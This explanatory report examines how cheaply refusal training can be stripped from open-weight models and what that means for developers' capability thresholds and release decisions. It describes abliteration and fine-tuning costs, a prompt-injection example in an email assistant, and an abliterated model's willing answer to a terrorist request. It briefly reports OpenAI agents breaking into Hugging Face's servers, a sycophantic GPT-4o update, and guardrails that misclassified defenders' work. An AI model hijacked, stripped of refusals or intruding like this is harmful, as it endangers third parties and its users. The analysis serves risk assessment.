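# How removable refusal training affects the risk rating of open-weight AI models

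## Capability thresholds, safeguards and open weights

Companies that build large AI models usually decide whether to release one by weighing its capabilities against its protections. A company may still sell a model that could help someone break into computer networks if it judges that the protections will stop customers from using it that way. This comparison is harder when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because whoever downloads the model can change it.

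### What publication takes out of the developer's hands

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network turns an input into a useful output. A model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or host, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

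Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. They class Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as closed models that customers can train further through the developer's interface. The risk depends on whether a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control.

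Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses several powers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists them as detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published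 a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch.

Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, can still take a model down. A determined person will look for a copy elsewhere, but Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse.

### Refusal training and the safeguards around a model

Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. Later stages adapt the model to its users. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

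Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request, but usually leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of material about software flaws might write a working attack program on request before refusal training. After the training it refuses, but most of the knowledge it would have used is still encoded in the weights.

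OpenAI's testing rules treat capability and refusal as separate. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, tells evaluators to measure those capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to make a separate variant if necessary. Testing such a variant would reveal little if refusal training erased the capability. AISI, an outside evaluator, saw the same separation when it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking exercises. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past these refusals with little effort and scored the model on what it could do.

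Refusal removal means any change to a model's weights that stops it refusing, whether through further training (fine-tuning) or direct editing (abliteration). Bengio and colleagues judge that safeguards such as refusal training are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

Refusal training is a model-level safeguard, a protection that lies in the weights. The host runs system-level safeguards around the model, such as a classifier, a separate program that reads each prompt or answer and blocks those that look harmful. OpenAI's framework treats refusals and monitoring as different grounds for confidence. Refusals are supposed to prevent a malicious user from using the ability. If the model does help, monitoring is supposed to let the host catch the user before the harm grows too large. A hosted model can have both, so if one fails, the other may still prevent serious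 harm.

A developer can release a classifier with open weights, and companies that build legitimate products on the model may welcome it. But Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the classifier.

| Protection | Where it lies | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | The developer can retrain the model when users find a way round | Goes out with each copy and lasts until someone changes the weights |
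| Classifier on prompts and answers | Around the model | Screens the traffic that passes through the host | Works only where the person running the model leaves it on |
| Usage monitoring | Around the model | The host can look for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see what happens on private machines |
| Account bans | Around the model | The host can cut off a customer | A person with a private copy needs no account |
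| Correction or withdrawal | Around the model | Takes effect for all users | Takes effect for those who choose to update |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is slightly too strong, since the same document ranks filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data among the most durable defences. Still, it explains why so much depends on refusals when a developer has filtered little or nothing.

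### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires safeguards or forbids release. One example is the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI assesses whether the ability could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

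Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI's later post, *strengthening cyber resilience*, puts the threshold more plainly, as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The framework requires automation, but the post also counts assistance, which could leave a human in charge of the attack, so a borderline model might meet only one of the two definitions.

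The level above High is "Critical", at which a model could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, placed a model at this level for the first time. OpenAI did so because it judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. The wording of both levels may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

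### Capability, residual risk and the decision to release

The label "High" describes a model's capability, though a reader could easily mistake it for a rating of risk. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and estimating that requires much more information than how well a model performs on a test.

AISI's work on open-weight models gives an example of a finding about capability alone. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a technically minded novice could solve to what requires an expert. It also had them attack simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four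 months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months before it. Nobody could work out from these results how likely it is that someone will use GLM-5.2 to shut down a hospital, and AISI itself cautions that its simulated networks had no active defenders.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, staff describe it in a separate document from the capabilities report, covering how the harm could occur, which safeguards stand in the way, how well they work, and what risk remains. Two releases of one model can therefore get the same capability finding but have very different residual risks. A model at the High cyber level might pose little danger behind a host's classifiers and monitoring, but releasing it for public download removes most of the safeguards that made that judgement reasonable.

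Releasing a model's weights can also change the finding about its capabilities. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, argue that evaluators can assess a hosted model as the provider runs it, but should assess an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through further training. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should likewise include fine-tuning in their tests if the company plans to release the weights. The same model can therefore be below a capability threshold as a hosted product but reach it when its weights are available to download.

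Two people could agree on every test result and every estimate of residual risk and still disagree about whether a release is acceptable, because that also depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow, and on the good the release would do. AISI, which takes the risks of open weights seriously, lists benefits such as private hosting, freedom from a provider's later changes, and safety research that requires access to the weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 that acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. CBS News, which reported the letter, also described an example of that need. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, guardrails on leading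 closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigative work because they misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

Developers can also set conditions on a release or widen access in stages. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release because it found that Astra had reached Critical. Z.AI says in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI that it first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

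### Jailbreaks and agent hijacking

Evaluators also report how well models withstand attack, and two kinds of attack are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as one for weapon-building instructions. The people at risk are third parties. Unlike refusal removal, a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so it can work on a hosted model.

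An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by reading email, browsing websites or editing code. In agent hijacking, an attacker with no access to the agent targets its user by planting instructions in material the agent will read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives stealing the user's sensitive data and running malicious code as typical aims. For example, a stranger might email a manager whose inbox is sorted by an AI assistant, with a buried instruction to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. The manager asked for nothing harmful, so a model could be excellent at refusing weapons questions and still follow the stranger's instruction. The person running the agent also has good reason to keep its defences in place, whereas someone who holds the weights and wants to jailbreak the model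 has reason to remove them.

A jailbreak test measures how well a model's refusals withstand adversarial prompts when its weights are unchanged. Suppose a developer finds that its model has reached the High cyber level, but rates the residual risk as low because the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and withstands most jailbreaks. That reasoning may be sound for a hosted model, because the developer controls who can alter the weights and can fall back on monitoring if the refusals fail. If the developer publishes the weights, the measured refusal rate applies only to the version it uploaded, and it cannot stop others from removing the refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore make the residual risk of an open model depend largely on whether its safety training survives further training by others, and they want developers to report such estimates with wider uncertainty than those for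 hosted models.

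## How developer frameworks combine capability with safeguards

Developers' frameworks set out how a company uses test results to decide whether to release a model. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its safeguards and to base its decision on the result with safeguards. Since 2025, it has measured capability first and examined the safeguards separately. Anthropic began with rules that required particular protections for particular capabilities, and now also publishes long reports in which it argues for an overall level of risk. Many of the protections in these documents are designed for models that the company hosts, so it takes some work to see what they imply for open weights.

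### OpenAI's two scores

The first Preparedness Framework, a beta version (OpenAI, 2023), gave each model a "pre-mitigation" score for the danger it posed without safety measures and a "post-mitigation" score for the danger that remained with them. Each score could be low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI scored four areas separately: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself without human help.

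The levels described what a model could do. A model rated medium in cybersecurity would make attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. A model rated high could, with suitable tools, develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out an attack from start to finish once someone gave it a detailed strategy.

To get the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI planned to look for the "worst known case". Its staff would test the base model with custom prompts, and also test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, all without safeguards. They would then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, again looking for the worst known case.

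OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. If the pre-mitigation score reached high in any area, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to strengthen its security to stop anyone from bypassing the safeguards by stealing the model.

Suppose a model scored high for cybersecurity risk before mitigation, and refusal training and a classifier lowered the score to medium. OpenAI could then sell access to the model while keeping its weights under tight security. The rule on access depended on the rule on security, because the medium score was accurate only while the weights stayed with OpenAI.

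### Why the two scores converge for an open model

If OpenAI published that model's weights, anyone running a copy could switch off the classifier and remove the refusals. They would then have the model that OpenAI scored before mitigation, and its rating would be high again.

Let s(M) be a model's post-mitigation score, measured with a set of safeguards M in place, and let s(∅) be its pre-mitigation score, measured with no safeguards. If an attacker can remove a subset R of the safeguards, the score that matters after release is s(M − R). If the attacker can remove every safeguard, R equals M and the score is s(∅), so measuring s(M) adds nothing to the rating.

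How far the pre- and post-mitigation scores converge depends on which safeguards the developer has used. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave five examples. Two of them, confining access and knowledge within the company to small groups and deploying only to trusted users, don't help once anyone can download the model. The third, refusals, can be removed. The fourth, warning distribution partners, might lead a hosting site to take down a dangerous copy, but other copies would probably survive. The fifth, cutting hazardous material out of the training data, is harder to reverse because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. The two scores could therefore stay apart for an open model if its developer had filtered the data well, although one could argue that filtering lowers the model's capability and so belongs in the pre-mitigation score.

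The 2023 framework directed evaluators to look for the worst known case, which for a model whose weights are about to be published surely includes someone removing its refusals. It didn't direct them to exclude removable safeguards before calculating the post-mitigation score, but on this reading, OpenAI could have published a model's weights only if the model scored medium or below without those safeguards.

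These scores were supposed to reflect what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. How many people will tamper with the model after downloading it is therefore less relevant to the scores than to a forecast of how much misuse will follow a release.

The post-mitigation score had a weakness even for hosted models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that safeguards usually work when someone asks a harmful question directly, but that users can get round them with a jailbreak. A model could therefore earn a low post-mitigation score just by refusing the test questions. OpenAI took a similar view in the change log of the 2025 framework, where it called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach".

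The commentary also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its promise to test fine-tuned versions. If that is right, some pre-mitigation scores may also have been too low, making them a poor guide to what people could do with an open model.

### From capabilities report to release decision

The 2025 framework dropped the low and medium levels and the second round of capability tests. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and again when OpenAI changes the conditions of an existing deployment so much that the earlier reports no longer apply. OpenAI gives releasing the weights as an example of such a change. If OpenAI has approved a model as a hosted product because of its monitoring and account bans, it can't rely on that approval to release the weights.

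OpenAI staff begin with a capabilities report. They run automated tests, deciding in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They can follow up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group isn't bound by the test scores and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence.

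Some of OpenAI's thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A newer model could therefore count as High even if an open-weight model from 2025 already gave such help. OpenAI considers rival models' capabilities at a later stage, when it judges the safeguards.

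OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that testing should find an upper bound. Evaluators could estimate one by adding a safety margin to their results, but the framework doesn't mention a margin. The objection is more serious for open weights, because OpenAI can't add safeguards to other people's copies if someone later discovers how to draw out much greater abilities.

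If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff write a safeguards report. They list the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and set a standard for how well each safeguard must work. They then assess the remaining risk. Where the danger comes from malicious users, OpenAI can argue that users won't be able to get dangerous help ("robustness"), that monitoring will catch them in time ("usage monitoring"), or that the people with access won't misuse it ("trust-based access"). Every plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one of these arguments.

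The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and how much danger other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, although the board can reverse that decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

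OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently" minimize a risk in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new version. According to the commentary, the standard is still very vague because the framework lists suitable kinds of safeguard without stating how much assurance they must provide. Two members of the advisory group could therefore agree on how much work it would take to remove a model's refusals and still disagree about whether the refusals were sufficient.

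### The safeguards report when the weights are public

To publish the weights of a model that had reached High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI would need a safeguards report for that release. Most of the usual arguments in such a report would be hard to make.

For robustness, the framework suggests evidence such as jailbreak benchmark results, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, all of which concerns jailbreaks rather than refusal removal. It also suggests that testers attack the safeguards and record their success against the resources they used. OpenAI could ask those testers to attack the weights too. If they removed the refusals with few resources, OpenAI would have to count that against the release in the report.

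OpenAI's list of measures that could support a robustness argument also includes filtering the training data and "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a model. Unlike refusal training, both target the knowledge itself, so they might still support the argument after the model's weights are published. A later section covers how well they last.

The usage-monitoring argument would fail almost completely. OpenAI would normally support it with figures for how accurately its monitors detect misuse, how quickly staff respond, and how long they take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. It couldn't produce these figures for copies of the model on other people's machines.

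Trust-based access could still work if a developer limited who received the weights. OpenAI lists releasing weights among the access conditions it might vary between users, so it could give them to a vetted organisation if it had good reason to expect responsible use and good security. This would not work for a public release, because anyone could download the weights.

The framework deals separately with models that might cause harm on their own, and the same problem arises there. OpenAI can argue that people or other AI systems would oversee the model's actions, or that the surrounding system would deny it the tools and permissions it needed. But whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to keep those protections. OpenAI can also argue that the model has good values or follows instructions reliably, but these are trained behaviours that someone else can train away. That leaves the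 argument that the model isn't capable of carrying out such harm by itself.

So if a model is at High when OpenAI wants to publish it, OpenAI has to justify the release mainly through measures such as data filtering. The more promising route is to show in the capabilities report that the model stays below High even after fine-tuning. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before publishing its weights, as the section on testing describes.

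*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models behind an API, which a company can withdraw if people clearly misuse them. It also says that small-scale misuse is likely to come to light before anything larger. People might well notice early misuse of an open model too, but the developer could no longer withdraw it.

Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude in their framework that an open model's residual risk depends largely on how well its safety training survives further training. OpenAI's staff could reach the same conclusion, but they would have to work it out from general rules.

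### OpenAI's additions in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said its earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

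The newer document has no separate rule for open weights, but several of its general rules would apply to them. Staff must consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI can't deploy the model without further measures. The company must also allow for safety margins, which partly addresses the complaint about lower bounds.

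When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must also document its reasons and any reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. If an open model's safety depended on refusals, those conditions would have to include refusal removal. The release would then be difficult to defend, because it would rely on refusals that OpenAI itself expected to be removed.

The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after deployment and other system-level safeguards may be the best way to address this risk, and that tests before release may be less useful. That plan is reasonable for a hosted model, but with an open-weight model OpenAI would be relying on safeguards it couldn't operate.

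OpenAI announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August post that followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical. The revision is supposed to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI still used the existing framework when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It doesn't appear to have published a successor to the 2025 version by mid-November.

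The approach described in the August post would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which the post doesn't discuss. OpenAI relies on monitoring, on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on security measures that limit what a model can reach. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Someone who planned to misuse a private copy wouldn't pay for that computing power, and other users might not want to either.

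OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage, from training through use by the company's own employees to public release. The company uses several layers of protection in case one fails, and it relies more on alignment and system-level controls as access to a model widens. If OpenAI published the weights, it would lose the system-level controls just as access became widest. It would then have to rely mostly on alignment, even though anyone could retrain the model.

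### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's example, a model that knows enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon might need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights.

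As in OpenAI's 2025 method, a finding about capability creates a need for safeguards, and a good refusal rate doesn't change the finding. Anthropic has since changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a good deal, introducing version 3.3 in May 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July. The current version includes a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry, and rules for Risk Reports and their review by outside experts.

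One of Anthropic's strongest commitments was to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. A later section discusses this argument.

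A Risk Report is more like a long argument than a scorecard. In the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, Anthropic defends a series of numbered claims and uses them to reach an overall assessment of the risk. Two of these claims are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

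This format lets a reader check which claims would still hold if the weights were public. For example, Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It would need a new argument for that claim if anyone could download the model and train it to behave badly. The claim about covert capabilities might need less revision, since it concerns what the model can do.

### Whether weight security rules out open release

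Some frameworks require a company to protect a model's weights from theft once the model reaches a certain level of capability. It is hard to see how a company could justify openly releasing a model dangerous enough to need this protection.

The argument depends on why the company is guarding the weights. A thief, like anyone who downloads published weights, gets the model without the host's classifiers, monitoring and account checks, and can remove its refusals. If the company guards the weights to stop people using the model without these safeguards, publishing them defeats the requirement. If it only wants to protect trade secrets, or to stop intruders from tampering with its own copy, it could publish the weights without contradicting itself.

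The argument works best for OpenAI's 2023 framework, because OpenAI stated why it required security for models that scored high before mitigation. It wanted to stop anyone from circumventing its safeguards through "exfiltration", which means copying the model out of the company's systems. It suggested that it might have to run such a model only in restricted environments. Publishing the model's weights would have created the situation that the rule was meant to prevent.

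The 2025 framework is less clear. A model that reaches High in any of the three areas needs strong security, including strict limits on access. For AI self-improvement, security is the only safeguard the framework specifies at High, so publishing the weights would remove the only one required. But OpenAI says a system needs the security controls while the company is developing it. It also doesn't forbid releasing the weights, but treats a release as a reason for a new review. OpenAI could therefore argue that the controls apply only until it has decided what to do with a model. It would still have to explain why a model at High no longer needs strong protection once it is released.

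That would be even harder to explain for a model at Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It would make little sense for the company to publish weights it wouldn't run on some of its own computers.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't support the argument. It calls for the protection of "unreleased" weights, so the rule stops applying to a model's weights once OpenAI publishes them. The rule on residual risk could still prevent the release.

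The argument holds for Anthropic's if-then commitments, as the company describes them, at least where a capability calls for protection against both misuse and theft. The Anthropic Risk Report also lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions when staff use models inside the company. Publishing the weights would therefore weaken part of Anthropic's case in that report, whatever the policy requires.

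One objection to this argument is that theft puts the weights in the hands of a few people, most of them presumably hostile, while publication also gives them to researchers and to people defending computer networks. A company could decide that these benefits outweigh the danger. But that would be a reason to change the security requirement or make an exception to it, since the people the requirement was meant to keep out would still get the weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, under conditions that a later section examines.

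A company can also avoid the conflict by keeping its most capable model secure and publishing a smaller one, or one trained without the hazardous material. The security requirement wouldn't apply to the published model as long as it stayed below the threshold when evaluators fine-tuned it as an attacker would.

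## Why refusals earn little credit once weights are public

A framework for severe harm is mainly meant to address the few people who will remove a capable model's refusals after downloading it. A developer could argue that the refusals still make the release safer, since they come with every copy and most people who download the model will probably leave them in place, but this argument doesn't cover those few people.

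### The argument from removability

Evaluators judge a safeguard against a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, what they want, and what skills and money they have. Take a small group that hopes to make a chemical weapon, knows little chemistry, and is prepared to spend several months on it. The argument against giving an open-weight model much credit for its refusals has four premises:

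1. A safeguard lowers the risk from someone only as far as it holds against that person.
2. Once the weights are public, the people in the threat model can get them.
3. Removing the refusals costs little compared with the rest of a serious attack.
4. The model keeps most of its capability without them.

If all four are true, refusals barely lower the risk from this group, and evaluators should rate the model almost as if it never refused.

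The premise about safeguards is close to common sense. A password on an office computer keeps out a nosy colleague but not the technician who can reset it, and publishing a model's weights puts every user in the technician's position. The claims about cost and capability are empirical and could be false of a particular model. If removing a model's refusals cost millions of dollars or left it unable to do chemistry, the developer could fairly count the refusals as a protection.

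A model with no useful knowledge of chemistry can't help the group whether or not it refuses, so discounting refusals doesn't by itself mean a model is dangerous. Refusals may also still stop someone who asks on impulse and gives up when the model declines.

### A worked example

The argument can be written as a short calculation. Let C be the chance that a compliant model gives the group help without which its attack would fail. Let s be the chance that the refusals hold when the group uses the model as published. Let q be the chance that the group uses a copy whose refusals have been removed, either by the group or by someone else.

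With probability q, the group faces no refusals, and its chance of decisive help is C. With probability 1 − q it faces them, and they fail with probability 1 − s, so its chance is C(1 − s). Adding the two cases gives

residual risk = qC + (1 − q)(1 − s)C = C(1 − s(1 − q)).

This is only the probability part of the risk. An evaluator would also need to know how many groups will try and how much harm each could do.

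Suppose C is 0.6 and s is 0.95. These numbers and the others in the table are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Chance that the group has no refusals to face (q) | Residual risk if refusals hold 95% of the time | Residual risk if refusals hold 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.543 | 0.541 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

When nobody can change the weights, refusals cut the risk from 0.6 to 0.03. When the group has a 90% chance of getting round them by changing the weights (q = 0.9), they cut it only to 0.543. Improving the refusals also helps much less in that case. Raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the risk on this measure by 80% for a hosted model, but by less than half a percent when q is 0.9.

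The formula treats the three quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. People have more reason to remove the refusals from a model that could really help them, so q is likely to rise with C. If the refusals are so weak that a simple excuse gets past them, nobody needs to remove them, so q might be low because s is low. An evaluator who saw few people modifying a model therefore couldn't conclude that its refusals were working.

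### What it costs to remove refusals

In *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC Sentinel, 2026), Adam Hadley, who directs the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. In another case, a few dollars of fine-tuning undid the safety training of a commercial model that its owner still hosted. Closed models are therefore also vulnerable if customers can train them, although a host can at least inspect the training data and withdraw the service.

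Removing refusal training also takes less skill than it once did. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that someone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Tech Against Terrorism says that removal can cost nothing and takes minutes for smaller models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

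Many attackers wouldn't have to remove the refusals themselves, because they could download a copy that someone else had modified. Tech Against Terrorism found that such copies of popular open models appear online less than three days after the originals. Over the summer of 2026, it found copies of one Alibaba model within a day of the model's release, and these copies were advertised as having no refusals.

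The premise compares these costs with the cost of the rest of an attack, which neither Hadley nor the news reports estimate. For a chemical or biological attack, $200 is almost certainly a small addition, because the group also needs materials, equipment, a place to work and months of effort, all without attracting attention. The comparison is less clear for a cyberattack, where the model might do most of the work and the attacker might spend little on anything else. But the attacker would then be paying mainly to run the model, and would have to pay that whether or not it refused. For driving a van into a crowd, $200 could be a noticeable share of the cost, but someone planning that hardly needs a language model, so C is low to begin with.

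The size of the most capable open models limits who can run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a person could run on hardware at home. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". An evaluator can reasonably take the barrier into account, because it reduces the number of people who can misuse the model. But it would reduce that number just as much if the model had never learned to refuse, so it isn't a reason to give the refusals credit.

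Refusals still earn some credit for hindering people who can't run the model themselves but can use the original through a company that hosts it. These people face the refusals unless they rent enough machines to run a modified copy or find someone who offers one. The protection is roughly equal to the money and effort that takes, which could be a lot for a lone individual but probably isn't for a criminal business.

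A model's size doesn't seem to prevent the removal of its refusals. Hadley cites a July 2026 experiment in which researchers removed refusals in a targeted way from Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. He says that nobody outside the companies knows whether the newest and largest models would resist, and that he knows of no major open release whose developer published a test of how easily its safeguards come off. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker would before releasing it, but to measure the modified model's capabilities rather than how easily its safeguards came off.

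For some tasks, refusal training may provide little protection even before anyone removes it. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. In the formula, s was already low for this kind of work, and K3's limited ability contained the risk more than its refusals did.

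### What Tech Against Terrorism measured

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the largest comparison so far of how models respond to terrorists' requests with and without their refusals. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that it tested 162 models and ranked 134. Each model received 627 requests of the kind someone planning an attack would need answered. It was scored out of 100 on how consistently it refused, with more serious subjects weighted more heavily. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

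The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models, or three in five, failed by giving a complete answer. Another 51 gave useful advice, and the remaining two, both made by Anthropic, provisionally passed.

Open and closed models scored about the same in the form their developers released, but those scores don't measure how safe an open model is after someone modifies it. All 13 abliterated models failed, and the modified copies that Tech Against Terrorism compared with their originals scored far lower. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model from 2024, scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration. When a tester claimed to be a terrorist and asked how to attack people with a vehicle, the original declined. The modified copy replied, "I'm glad you're giving me advance notice!" and listed 18 points.

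Falcon3-7B, a small model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had an excellent score of 99 as released. When asked how to make a terrorist organisation's sham charity look legitimate, it suggested volunteering for a real charity. An abliterated copy, which had been modified to remove refusals, offered 12 tactics. A high score therefore evidently doesn't mean that a model's refusals are hard to remove.

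These results support treating s as close to zero once someone has modified the weights, as the formula does. They provide much less evidence about C. Tech Against Terrorism itself says that its benchmark measures whether a model gives the user what they asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. A complete answer can be wrong or repeat what is in a library book. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model that might answer every question without providing much that a serious attacker needs. Its fall from 97 to 3 measures lost refusals and doesn't show a thirtyfold increase in danger.

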